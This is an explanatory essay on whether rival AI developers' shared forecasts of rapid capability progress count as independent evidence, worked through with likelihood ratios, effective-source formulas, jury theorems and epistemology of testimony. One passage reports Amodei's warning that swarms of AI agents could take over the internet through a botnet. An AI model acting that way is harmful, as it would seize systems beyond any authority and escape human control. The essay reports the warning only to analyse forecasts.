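# Whether agreement among competing AI developers is independent evidence of an AI capability trend

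## What do competing AI developers agree about, and what would independence mean?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers, researchers, computing power and investment, yet their leaders often make similar forecasts about how fast AI is improving. Listeners tend to treat this agreement as confirmation. If the developers would have made the same forecasts anyway, their agreement is almost no evidence of fast improvement, even if AI is in fact improving very fast.

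A well-known case of such agreement, from early 2025, concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. In September 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had written that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was possible in "a few thousand days". Fortune (2024) calculated this as between five and a half and nearly fourteen years. On 5 January 2025 Altman sounded much surer, writing in *Reflections*, a post on his blog, that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI".

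Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNBC the same month that he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two or three years (Browne, 2025, *AI that can match humans at any task will be here*). In a statement Anthropic published around the Paris AI summit in February, he said he expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in the autumn that AGI could arrive in as little as ten years. By late January, he told Kantrowitz (2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*) that it was "probably three to five years away".

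Many academics dismissed the forecasts as marketing spin, according to *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. But each side included people from both companies and universities. Yann LeCun, one of the doubters Barfield quoted, was chief AI scientist at Meta, which trains large models, while the prominent academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were warning about the dangers of powerful AI.

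### How far the agreement goes

By late 2026 all three men were describing progress in even stronger terms. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and announced the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that in early December Altman called the company's next models the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Days later he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI outruns human understanding and control. Altman also admitted that it was hard to have a strong intuition about what such models could do or how quickly, as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

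In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and he gave AI's growing ability to build its own successors as the main reason. In November, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain". Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis shortened his AGI forecast in October to two or three years.

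In September one developer declared that the AGI era had begun, and in October the head of another put AGI at least two years off. They can both be sincere because they define AGI differently. OpenAI's long-standing definition, which TIME quoted in January 2025, is a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. VentureBeat (2025) quoted another, looser OpenAI definition, AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* described a third, agreed with Microsoft, under which AGI is AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

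Hassabis sets a stricter standard for AGI. In his interview with Kantrowitz, he defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, and he wanted it to invent scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. His example was whether a system could have come up with relativity from what Einstein knew at the time, and he has since proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI. A model could do most paid office work and fail that test completely. Amodei's "country of geniuses" describes a population of systems rather than a single one. In January 2026 he compared it to 50 million Nobel Prize winners, according to *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

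The forecast dates also differ. Browne's March 2025 article reported Amodei's forecast of two or three years and a new one from Hassabis of five to ten. Counted from the month each man spoke, Amodei's range ended in early 2028 and Hassabis's began in 2030. Hassabis's forecast had also changed considerably since he spoke to Kantrowitz two months earlier. In 2026 he returned to three to five years, and he repeated that forecast several times before shortening it in October. The Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) traced the later changes in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

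| When Hassabis spoke | His forecast for AGI | Years it points to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | Kantrowitz |
| March 2025 | five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Browne |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| June 2026 | three to five years, give or take one | 2029 to 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

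The Paper presented the October forecast as his most urgent yet, and it did predict the shortest wait so far. But the forecast still falls within the calendar window he gave in January 2025, so most of the apparent acceleration over those 21 months is just time passing. A listener who counted each shorter wait as new information would be counting the same opinion more than once.

### Four claims that sound alike

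What the leaders do share is easier to see after separating four claims that headlines, and sometimes the leaders themselves, run together.

The first is a capability trend, which is the measured rate at which AI systems have improved at defined tasks up to now. For example, on one set of software and computer tasks, AI systems in 2020 could do jobs that take a human expert a couple of seconds, and by 2024 they could do jobs that take almost an hour. Anyone with the tasks and the models can check such a claim.

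A forecast that the trend will continue is a separate claim that nobody can check yet. It depends on factors the measurements don't cover, such as whether developers keep getting money and chips and finding new ideas.

A third kind of claim is a date for a milestone. It needs everything the forecast needs, plus a definition of the milestone and a judgement about how far along the trend it lies. Developers differ most on this kind of claim, and it is also the kind the academics objected to. The survey respondents doubted that current methods would ever reach AGI, but someone with that doubt could still accept every measurement of progress so far.

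The fourth claim is a warning of danger, which can depend closely on the other claims. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and he based the worry on the accelerating rate of progress. A reader could accept that progress is accelerating and still doubt the warning, because it also assumes that the agents would behave badly and that defences would fail. Rivals have come to agree on warnings too. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that in September 2026 other leaders joined Amodei's call for a slowdown. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by the end of November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted developers to agree on limits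 to superintelligence.

Altman's sentence of January 2025 fits none of the four exactly. It is closest to a forecast of continued progress, because saying that a company knows how to build something implies that no unsolved problem stands in the way. VentureBeat noted that the post gave no timeline. Two weeks later, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, Altman told excited followers to lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025).

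The developers agree most closely that progress has been fast and will continue to be fast. Suppliers, the companies that sell developers chips, memory or data-centre capacity, say the same, sometimes from the same platform. *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) reports that Altman called the rate of change "astonishing" at an Amazon Web Services conference, where he shared the stage with Matt Garman, that company's chief executive. Practitioners, who build or use AI systems at work, say it from experience. A programmer, for example, may notice that this year's model finishes jobs that last year's could not. Developers know about models they have not released, suppliers know about orders, and practitioners know whether the systems work in everyday use.

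### What one statement is worth, and what three are worth

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure in probability theory of how much a statement should change a listener's belief in a claim. It is the probability of the statement being made if the claim is true, divided by the probability of it being made if the claim is false. Multiplying the listener's earlier odds on the claim by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after hearing the statement.

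Suppose a listener gives a 50% chance to the claim that AI systems will keep improving at their recent rate for two more years. A developer's chief executive then announces that progress is not slowing down. To use invented numbers, the listener thinks the executive would be 90% likely to say this if the claim were true and 60% likely if it were false, since the company has investors to reassure. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 1.5:1 and the probability rises from 50% to 60%. If the announcement came instead from an equally well-informed speaker who was 90% likely to make it if the claim were true but only 10% likely if it were false, the ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to 90%. The second speaker's announcement is stronger evidence only because that speaker would be less likely to make it if progress were slowing.

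Suppose two more chief executives make the same announcement, and each announcement alone also has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the three statements are conditionally independent, the listener can multiply their ratios (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4), which raises the probability to 77%. If the second and third executives would have repeated whatever the first one said, their statements add nothing and the probability stays at 60%.

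Two reports are conditionally independent if, once the truth is fixed, learning one tells a listener nothing more about the other. In symbols, for reports *A* and *B* and a claim *T*:

P(*A* and *B* | *T*) = P(*A* | *T*) × P(*B* | *T*)

and the same equation has to hold when *T* is false. The word "conditionally" matters here. Two good thermometers in a garden will nearly always show about the same temperature, because both respond to the weather, and nobody would want them to disagree. The trouble comes when their *errors* go together. With both thermometers on the same sunny wall, a reading five degrees too high on one makes a high reading on the other much more likely, and looking at the second is then little better than looking at the first one twice.

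### How independence fails

Even people who never confer can lose independence by relying on the same evidence. If two friends each honestly report that a train is cancelled after reading the same departure board, an error on the board makes them both wrong. The convergence of early 2025 partly resembles this. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it was testing o3, one of a new series of models built to reason through problems, and everyone in the industry could see the announcement. If three leaders changed their minds over the same results, their agreement would be some evidence that they had read those results correctly, because a misreading by one of them would stand out. But it would be weaker evidence of a trend than agreement based on three separate sets of results.

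Developers can also lose their independence by listening to one another. Witnesses to a road accident who discuss it before the police arrive will give statements that match more closely than their memories did. The leaders of AI companies have plenty of chances to compare views. Hassabis and Amodei appeared together at Davos in "The Day After AGI", a conversation the World Economic Forum later released as a podcast. Some rivals also used to work together. Amodei was at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic, and Altman mentioned in *Reflections* that colleagues had split off and become competitors.

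A shared motive can also make developers' agreement less independent. Three estate agents might each tell a couple that this is a good time to buy. They may never have met, and each may have studied a different part of town, but all three earn a commission only if the couple buys. If the couple knew exactly how often agents say "buy" in a bad market, each opinion would be weak evidence, but three would be stronger than one. Because the couple don't know this, learning that one agent exaggerates gives them good reason to suspect the other two. Kristian Kersting, a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, took roughly this view of the AI companies when he told Barfield that they had made big investments which "have to pay off".

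Something similar can happen even when everyone is sincere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies betting on them. If so, the heads of those companies would tend to agree whether or not their optimism was justified.

Two reasonable intuitions about rivals conflict here. One is that competitors have no reason to support one another's claims, and these competitors do not much like each other. In *How to think about the AI gods*, a summary of the journalist Kevin Roose's account of the three men, VandeHei (2026) described Amodei as deeply distrustful of Altman. VandeHei also described Hassabis as long sceptical of scaling laws, the regular gains that come from training models with more computing power, on which the other two built their lead. Hassabis therefore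 has good reason to say publicly that his rivals are overselling their method, and Kantrowitz found him quick to criticise people who hype AI for business reasons. If even he gives short timelines, the argument goes, he must have seen something that convinced him.

The other intuition is that rivals in one industry all promote the same claim. Barfield noted that predictions of imminent AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. Developers compete to build AGI first, and each needs investors to believe that it is achievable and close. On this view, the quarrels between the three men are irrelevant, because arguing about who will build AGI first assumes that it can be built.

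Which intuition applies may depend on the claim. OpenAI has an obvious interest in disputing a claim that Anthropic's model is better than its own. It has far less interest in disputing a claim that AI models in general will soon become much more capable, because investors who accept that claim will pay more for stakes in both companies.

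## How much does agreement prove when the sources are linked?

Agreement is much stronger evidence when the sources are conditionally independent, because their likelihood ratios can then be multiplied. Suppose five developers each predict that AI will keep improving fast, and each prediction has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the predictions are conditionally independent, their combined ratio is 3⁵, or 243, and a listener who started at 50% should now be 99.6% sure. If four of the developers would have repeated whatever the fifth said, the combined ratio is still 3, and the listener should be only 75% sure.

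The leaders of AI companies are surely partly linked as sources, so a listener needs a way to estimate how many independent sources they amount to. That number depends a good deal on how they are linked.

### Errors that overlap

The simplest link is an error that the sources partly share. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, considered sources that each estimate the same unknown number. They showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller set of independent ones. The size of that smaller set is the effective number of sources. For *n* equally accurate estimates, where the errors of any two have the same correlation *r* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the effective number is:

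*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The formula comes from splitting each error into a part that all the sources share and a part that belongs to one source alone. If five developers all rely on a test that overstates what AI models can do, they share that error. If one of them also misjudges its own unreleased model, that error is individual. Averaging the five estimates shrinks the individual parts, because some will be too high and others too low, but leaves the shared part unchanged. A correlation of *r* means that the shared part accounts for a fraction *r* of each error's variance, the standard measure of spread. The average of *n* linked estimates therefore has *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times the variance of a single estimate. The average of *m* independent estimates has 1/*m* times that variance, and the formula gives the *m* at which the two are equal.

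With five sources and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent sources is 5 divided by 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more sources hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, or about 1.67 here.

| Correlation between errors | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.67 |
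| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The effective number can also be used to correct the combined likelihood ratio of 243. If the errors follow a normal distribution and all five developers give the same forecast, the ratio is 3 raised to the power of 1.47, or about 5. A listener who initially gave the trend a 50% probability would then give it 83%, instead of 99.6%. No matter how many more developers agreed, the ratio would not rise above about 6.2.

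Clemen and Winkler found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly. People evidently had trouble believing this, since six years later *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991), a note in the same journal, tried to explain the result intuitively and described it as "surprising" in its subtitle.

In practice, *r* is hard to estimate. It is the correlation between the sources' errors, so researchers can't calculate it from the forecasts alone. Five forecasts may be close together because all five are accurate. To estimate *r* directly, a researcher needs cases where the same sources made forecasts and the outcomes are now known. A correlation of 0.6 for AI developers is only an illustration.

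Researchers have been able to do this measurement in climate science. Climate forecasters usually treat the average of many computer models as the best prediction. *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) points out that this assumes the models are statistically independent and spread evenly around the truth. The paper tests the assumption on 24 leading models by examining how well each one reproduced known broad features of the twentieth-century climate. It estimates the effective number of independent models in two ways and finds that it is much smaller than 24, with each added model bringing less new information than the one before.

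Some of this overlap has an obvious cause. In a thesis on the same problem, *On the effective number of climate models*, Pennell (2009) noted that some models share parts of their code and that some research centres had contributed more than one model. But Pennell and Reichler found similarities across all the models, including those from different centres. By the formula above, even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair would reduce 24 models to about seven.

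Treating such models as independent leads to some very confident conclusions. julesandjames' *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), a post on a blog by climate researchers, applied this assumption to the models in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The resulting 90% range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was only 2.7 to 3.4°C, which the post called absurd.

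Climate modellers built their models in similar ways, so the models were alike. The modellers were mostly not copying one another's answers, and they had no obvious reason to want the same errors. Rival AI developers could likewise make the same mistakes without any contact or any wish to mislead, and anyone who checked only for copying would miss those shared mistakes.

### When more unanimity means less

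In the effective-number formula, each extra source that agrees adds a little evidence. But if the sources are linked in a different way, further agreement can weaken the case.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that market pressure is so strong that every developer predicts fast progress whatever the truth. Otherwise the developers speak independently, and each predicts fast progress with probability 0.9 if progress really will be fast and 0.3 if it won't. When *n* developers have spoken and all of them have predicted fast progress, the likelihood ratio is:

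(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ)

For one developer, the likelihood ratio is 0.92 divided by 0.44, or 2.1. It rises to 3.1 for two unanimous developers and 3.5 for three, then falls to 3.3 for five and 2.4 for ten. If there were no chance of pressure, the ratio for ten unanimous developers would be 59,049.

The ratio falls because the listener is weighing two explanations of the unanimity. Even if progress is fast, ten developers who speak freely and are each 90% likely to predict it will all do so only about 35% of the time, whereas developers under total pressure always will. A long unanimous run therefore starts to look like pressure, and predictions made under total pressure carry no information about AI. If a listener begins with a 50% chance of fast progress and a 20% chance of pressure, the probability of pressure should rise to 29% after one prediction of fast progress, 40%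 after three unanimous predictions and 59% after ten.

These inputs are all invented, and the 0.2 chance of pressure affects the ratio most. The table shows the ratio for smaller chances, with everything else the same.

| Developers, all predicting fast progress | 20% chance of pressure | 5% chance | 1% chance | No pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 9 |
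| 3 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 27 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 11.7 | 47.9 | 243 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 35.5 | 59,049 |

Someone who thinks total pressure is very unlikely can still learn a lot from five developers who agree, but even a 1% chance of it removes most of the likelihood ratio of 243. If the chance of total pressure is *p*, the likelihood ratio for unanimity can't exceed 1/*p*, so at 20% it stays below 5 however good the developers' judgement is. The same 20% chance makes fairly little difference to the ratio for a single developer, which falls from 3 to 2.1.

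The same pattern appears in different fields. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of archaeologists testing whether a Roman pot found in Britain came from a British or an Italian workshop. Their test for a trace element in British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so they repeat it. But 1% of pots, half of them British, come from workshops that added the element deliberately, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If every test is positive, the probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five tests and then falls towards 50%, because an ordinary British pot would probably have failed at least one test by then.

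Gunn and colleagues calculated how much unanimous witnesses prove in a police line-up, using error rates based on an earlier experiment. Witnesses had picked the true culprit 52% of the time and would pick an innocent suspect an estimated 13% of the time. Gunn and colleagues then added a 1% chance that the line-up was biased, for instance because the suspect looked conspicuous, and assumed that 90% of witnesses would then choose the suspect, guilty or not. If the chance of guilt was 50% beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise it to 95%. Even when only one line-up in ten thousand was biased, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three.

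A rule in ancient Jewish law fits this reasoning. The Sanhedrin, the high court, tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted the defendant if all 23 voted to convict. Gunn and colleagues modelled the court using modern estimates of how often juries err, and found that requiring at least one dissenting judge made false convictions substantially less likely. They warned that the exact figures could not be right, partly because judges talk to each other.

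Another of their cases, from cryptography, involves no human judgement. A standard test for prime numbers lets a non-prime through at most a quarter of the time, so repeating it 64 times should cut the risk to about one in 2¹²⁸. But a memory fault can make the test accept any number. The researchers put the chance of such a fault over a month at roughly 2.6 in ten trillion. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk that the repeated tests were supposed to leave, and further testing on the same machine does not reduce it.

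Gunn and colleagues noted that if the faulty test still responds slightly to the truth, confidence eventually recovers as results accumulate. The same applies to market pressure. Suppose developers under pressure predict fast progress with probability 0.98 if it is coming and 0.90 if it isn't. The ratio then rises very slowly instead of falling, from 4.6 for three unanimous developers to 5.4 for five and 6.3 for ten. So more agreement can mean less only if pressure almost completely overrides the evidence. It is much safer to claim that more agreement means far less than multiplication implies, since that requires only a modest chance of strong pressure.

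### Whether a follower adds anything

Both models represent the link between sources as a probability. Philosophers have argued about a more concrete link, in which one person believes something because another person does.

Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how an ordinary person should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it is sensible to side with the larger group. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if a thousand followers agree with the guru, their agreement doesn't make the view more credible, just as a rumour doesn't become more credible by passing through several people who never checked it.

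Goldman proved the point with likelihood ratios. Let X and Y be two people who both believe a claim *H*. The ratio for their combined testimony is the ratio for X alone, multiplied by:

P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is true) / P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is false)

If Y is a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the extra factor is 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y adopts X's opinions only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that percentage is the same for X's true and false beliefs. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

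Goldman accepted that a follower, Y, adds evidence if Y would sometimes have noticed that X was wrong. Y might have investigated separately, or might have listened to X's reasons, looked for objections X had missed, and found that none worked. In an example from Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, Chad copies a true-or-false answer from Beth in a logic exam but checks it, with a 50% chance of catching and correcting a mistake. Suppose Beth is right five times in six and Chad never spoils a correct answer. Beth's answer alone should leave an onlooker 83% confident. Chad is twice as likely to agree if she is right as if she is wrong, so his agreement should raise the onlooker's confidence to 91%.

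In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady disagreed with Goldman about followers who do *not* check, arguing that the principle behind the guru example is not true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate, explain his case with a weather forecaster. People who rely on the forecaster may know nothing about the weather but be good at telling which forecasters to trust. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record all follow that forecaster, a stranger has more reason to believe the forecast.

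Invented numbers can illustrate Coady's point. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or only 50% of the time. A forecast of a cold day then has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Now a neighbour repeats the forecast. She knows no meteorology, but she follows only forecasters she judges to be good, and those judgements are correct 80% of the time. Her agreement raises the ratio to 4.6, although she has no evidence of her own about the weather. More neighbours like her could not raise the ratio above 9, its value if the listener were certain that the forecaster was right 90% of the time.

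Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and rejected the general principle that a completely dependent belief adds no support. As Barnett recounts her argument, a follower's belief does add support if the follower checks the answer, or at least checks that the source is reliable. A follower who uncritically repeats the source adds none, but Lackey thought that a person who forms beliefs so irrationally is not the source's equal anyway, so a special principle about dependence is unnecessary.

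Barnett replied with a case in which everyone is equally competent and nobody copies. Millions of people tell the sex of chickens by watching how the birds strut, and one woman, Dawn, does it by watching how they move their heads. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. When Dawn says a particular chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should be undecided, because the millions all used the same method and so were certain to agree with each other.

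Barnett concluded that the value of agreement depends on how predictable it was. If an onlooker could have been certain in advance that the second person would agree with the first, their shared belief is worth only as much as one person's belief alone. This also goes a long way towards settling the argument between Goldman and Coady. A neighbour's agreement with a forecaster is new evidence if it reveals that she trusts the forecaster, but it adds nothing if the listener already knew that. In Goldman's terms, Coady's follower is discriminating after all, since she is more likely to follow good forecasters, who are more often right.

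Second-hand agreement among AI developers therefore isn't automatically worthless. The head of one AI company is unusually well placed to judge a rival's forecasts. But that person's agreement counts only if they would have withheld it after judging the forecasts to be poor, and a leader who needs investors to expect fast progress might agree anyway.

Alexandra (2014) raised a similar doubt about rumours in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*. Coady had argued that rumours usually become more credible as they spread, because people tend to drop the implausible ones. Alexandra accepted that this happens in some settings, such as workplaces, where rumours tend to be accurate because colleagues care whether they are true and often know something relevant. But in a group that already shares a false belief, the rumours that survive will be the ones that fit it. If AI companies tend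 to attract optimists, as Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested, their acceptance of each other's optimistic forecasts is weak evidence that those forecasts are right.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener may treat experts as independent until there is evidence that they aren't. Goldman thought this a poor default because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third party. On that view, anyone who wants to count the developers as several sources needs to show first that they are at least partly independent.

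### Juries and common causes

The most famous argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that every juror is right with the same probability, above one half, and that the jurors are conditionally independent. The majority is then more likely to be right as the jury grows, with a probability that approaches certainty. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a jury of three, 75% in a jury of eleven, and 98% in a jury of 101.

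Jurors who hear the same trial are unlikely to be conditionally independent. Suppose the evidence is misleading in 10% of trials. When the evidence is sound, each juror is right 70% of the time, and when it is misleading, each is right only 30% of the time. Overall, a juror is right 66% of the time, which easily meets Condorcet's standard for competence. But as the jury grows, its accuracy levels off at 90% instead of approaching 100%, because the majority is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading.

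The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have traced the problem to common causes of this kind. The jurors' remaining errors may well be independent once both the truth and the shared evidence are fixed. They aren't independent when only the truth is fixed, because one juror's mistake suggests that the evidence was misleading and that the others probably made the same mistake. A large group can still do better than a small one because individual slips cancel out. But its agreement reliably shows only how competent people read the evidence they had, and it can't be more trustworthy than that evidence.

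Barnett gives an example in which a good judge is redundant for a related reason. Dawn, this time taking a logic exam, asks three reliable friends who have worked separately and adopts the majority answer. If each friend is right five times in six, or 83% of the time, Dawn is right 93% of the time. She is the best source for anyone who can ask only one person, but her answer adds nothing for someone who has already seen her friends' three answers. An AI executive who forms a view by averaging opinion in the industry could be redundant in the same way.

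### What a dissenter adds

Dellsén argued in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a little disagreement often makes the majority view more believable than it would be if everyone agreed. His main example was a survey of climate research in which 97.1% of the abstracts that took a position endorsed human-caused global warming. He thought this was probably better evidence for a layperson than 100% would have been.

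His reasoning is about how the agreement came about. Experiments on conformity have found that the pressure to go along with a group is strongest when the group is unanimous and drops sharply once anyone dissents. Suppose that 51 of 100 experts accept a theory and nearly all the others then adopt it simply because it is the majority view. Dellsén called this "Groupthink", and it would normally end in unanimity. A few surviving dissenters therefore suggest that the experts made up their own minds. Early in the twentieth century, several French physicists reported seeing "N-rays", a supposed new form of radiation, after their eminent colleague René Blondlot announced that he had discovered it. No such rays existed. (Dellsén limited the argument to questions on which experts could plausibly be wrong. A lone dissenter does nothing to strengthen the case that the Earth is round.)

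The market-pressure model gives the same result, and the effect is surprisingly large. With a 20% chance of pressure, five developers who all predict fast progress give a likelihood ratio of 3.3. If one of the five dissents, the ratio rises to 11.6. The dissent counts against fast progress, but it also rules out total pressure, which makes the other four predictions much more believable. With only three developers, one dissent weakens the evidence overall, lowering the ratio from 3.5 to 1.3.

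Dissent strengthens the majority's case only if it would be very unlikely in a group that was merely conforming. If each developer under pressure has a 5% chance of dissenting, agreement among four out of five is still stronger evidence than agreement among all five, but only by 4.8 to 4.0. If the chance is 10%, unanimity is the stronger evidence, by 4.9 to 3.7.

The developers agree about the trend much more than they agree about anything else, so a related argument may fit them better. In *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, Dellsén considered experts who agree on one theory but disagree on others in the same field. He argued that people who accept a weak theory probably reach agreement too easily, and would tend to agree about the other theories as well. If they disagree about the others, their agreement on the first is more likely to rest on good evidence. Formally, the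 disagreement strengthens the consensus if experts who agree on a theory are more likely to disagree about the others when that theory is justified than when it isn't.

Dellsén cites a historian's study of a panel of geneticists that advised the American public on atomic radiation in 1956. The panel announced the findings its members agreed on but kept quiet about how much they disagreed on related points, apparently for fear of losing authority. If Dellsén is right, disclosing those disagreements could have made the agreed findings more convincing.

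AI developers do disagree about scaling laws and about the definition and date of AGI. These disagreements are good evidence that their leaders don't agree about everything out of politeness or habit. They are weaker evidence that market pressure doesn't explain the shared forecast, because that pressure would affect the forecast but have little effect on definitions or methods. Dellsén's condition would then fail, since developers would be about as likely to disagree over definitions whether or not their forecast was justified.

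Differences between forecast dates may be even weaker evidence that the forecasts are independent. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes the opposite. He sometimes disagrees with her, and he is right more often than not, but someone who already knows Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. A chief executive who arbitrarily moved a rival's forecast by a year or two would produce the same kind of disagreement.

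Dissent about the trend itself would be more useful. LeCun's doubts in early 2025 showed that a senior figure at a developer could publicly reject the industry's optimism, but they were about the route to AGI rather than the trend. A closer test would be a case where a developer announced that its newest model had improved less than expected from the trend, while its rivals kept reporting fast progress.

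## What evidence do the developers share, and what can be checked from outside?

How correlated the developers' errors are depends largely on what evidence each of them uses. Much of that evidence is public, including papers, benchmark scores and forecasts. The rest is private, mainly unreleased models and training runs in progress. If five leaders make the same prediction from public evidence, a listener who has already read that evidence learns little from them. A prediction based on private results could be much more informative, provided the listener can trust the speaker's account of those results.

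### What the developers share

The leading developers all build their language models on the transformer, a type of neural network that researchers at Google published in 2017. If that design has a limit that nobody has found yet, it will probably surprise every developer.

Staff also carry unpublished knowledge from one company to another. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in August 2024. Some people move between developers and the organisations that test their models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, introduced the best-known trend graph in AI in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper's author notes list one contributor as at Anthropic and say that person's work was done at METR. Investors overlap too. In November 2025 Microsoft, already a major shareholder in OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

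METR's graph plots the time horizon of each new model, which is the length of task the model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. People across the industry cite it. *Against the METR graph*, an article in the online publication Transformer, reports that the team behind AI 2027, a widely read forecast from April 2025, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wrote in a 2025 letter that many people first came across the argument that AI matters through the graph. An error in the graph would therefore affect forecasts at several companies and many forecasts made outside them.

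People who share the same evidence can still disagree. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

The RAND report also noted that expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power had all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and treated this consistency "across independent methods" as a stronger signal. The methods are probably less independent than that. The researchers who answer surveys and the people who bet in markets can read the computing-power models, and all of them can see METR's graph.

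### Forecasters who ask the same AI models

Forecasters now share another source, the AI models themselves. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether models from rival developers make the same mistakes. Spiro put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all resolved between 2019 and 2025, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received the question with some background and replied with a probability. Its error was that probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

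The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and the highest was 0.82, between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. By the formula for the effective number of sources, three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent sources, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1.3. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, but the correlation was still 0.78 after the 154 most suspicious questions were dropped.

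The 0.77 correlation probably overstates what the models have in common. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would make identical errors, and so have a correlation of 1, even if all they shared was not knowing the answers. Some of the 0.77 must come from events that were hard to foresee. But some of it looks like common bias, because all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. The human forecasters on Metaculus did much better, with an average squared error of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model.

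The lean towards "yes" was largest on technology questions, at about 25 points. Human forecasters had shown almost exactly the same lean on technology before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and Spiro suggests that the models learnt such biases from what people had written. This bias would matter for AI forecasts because it would exaggerate the chance that technological events happen on time. However, the comparison included only 24 technology questions, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

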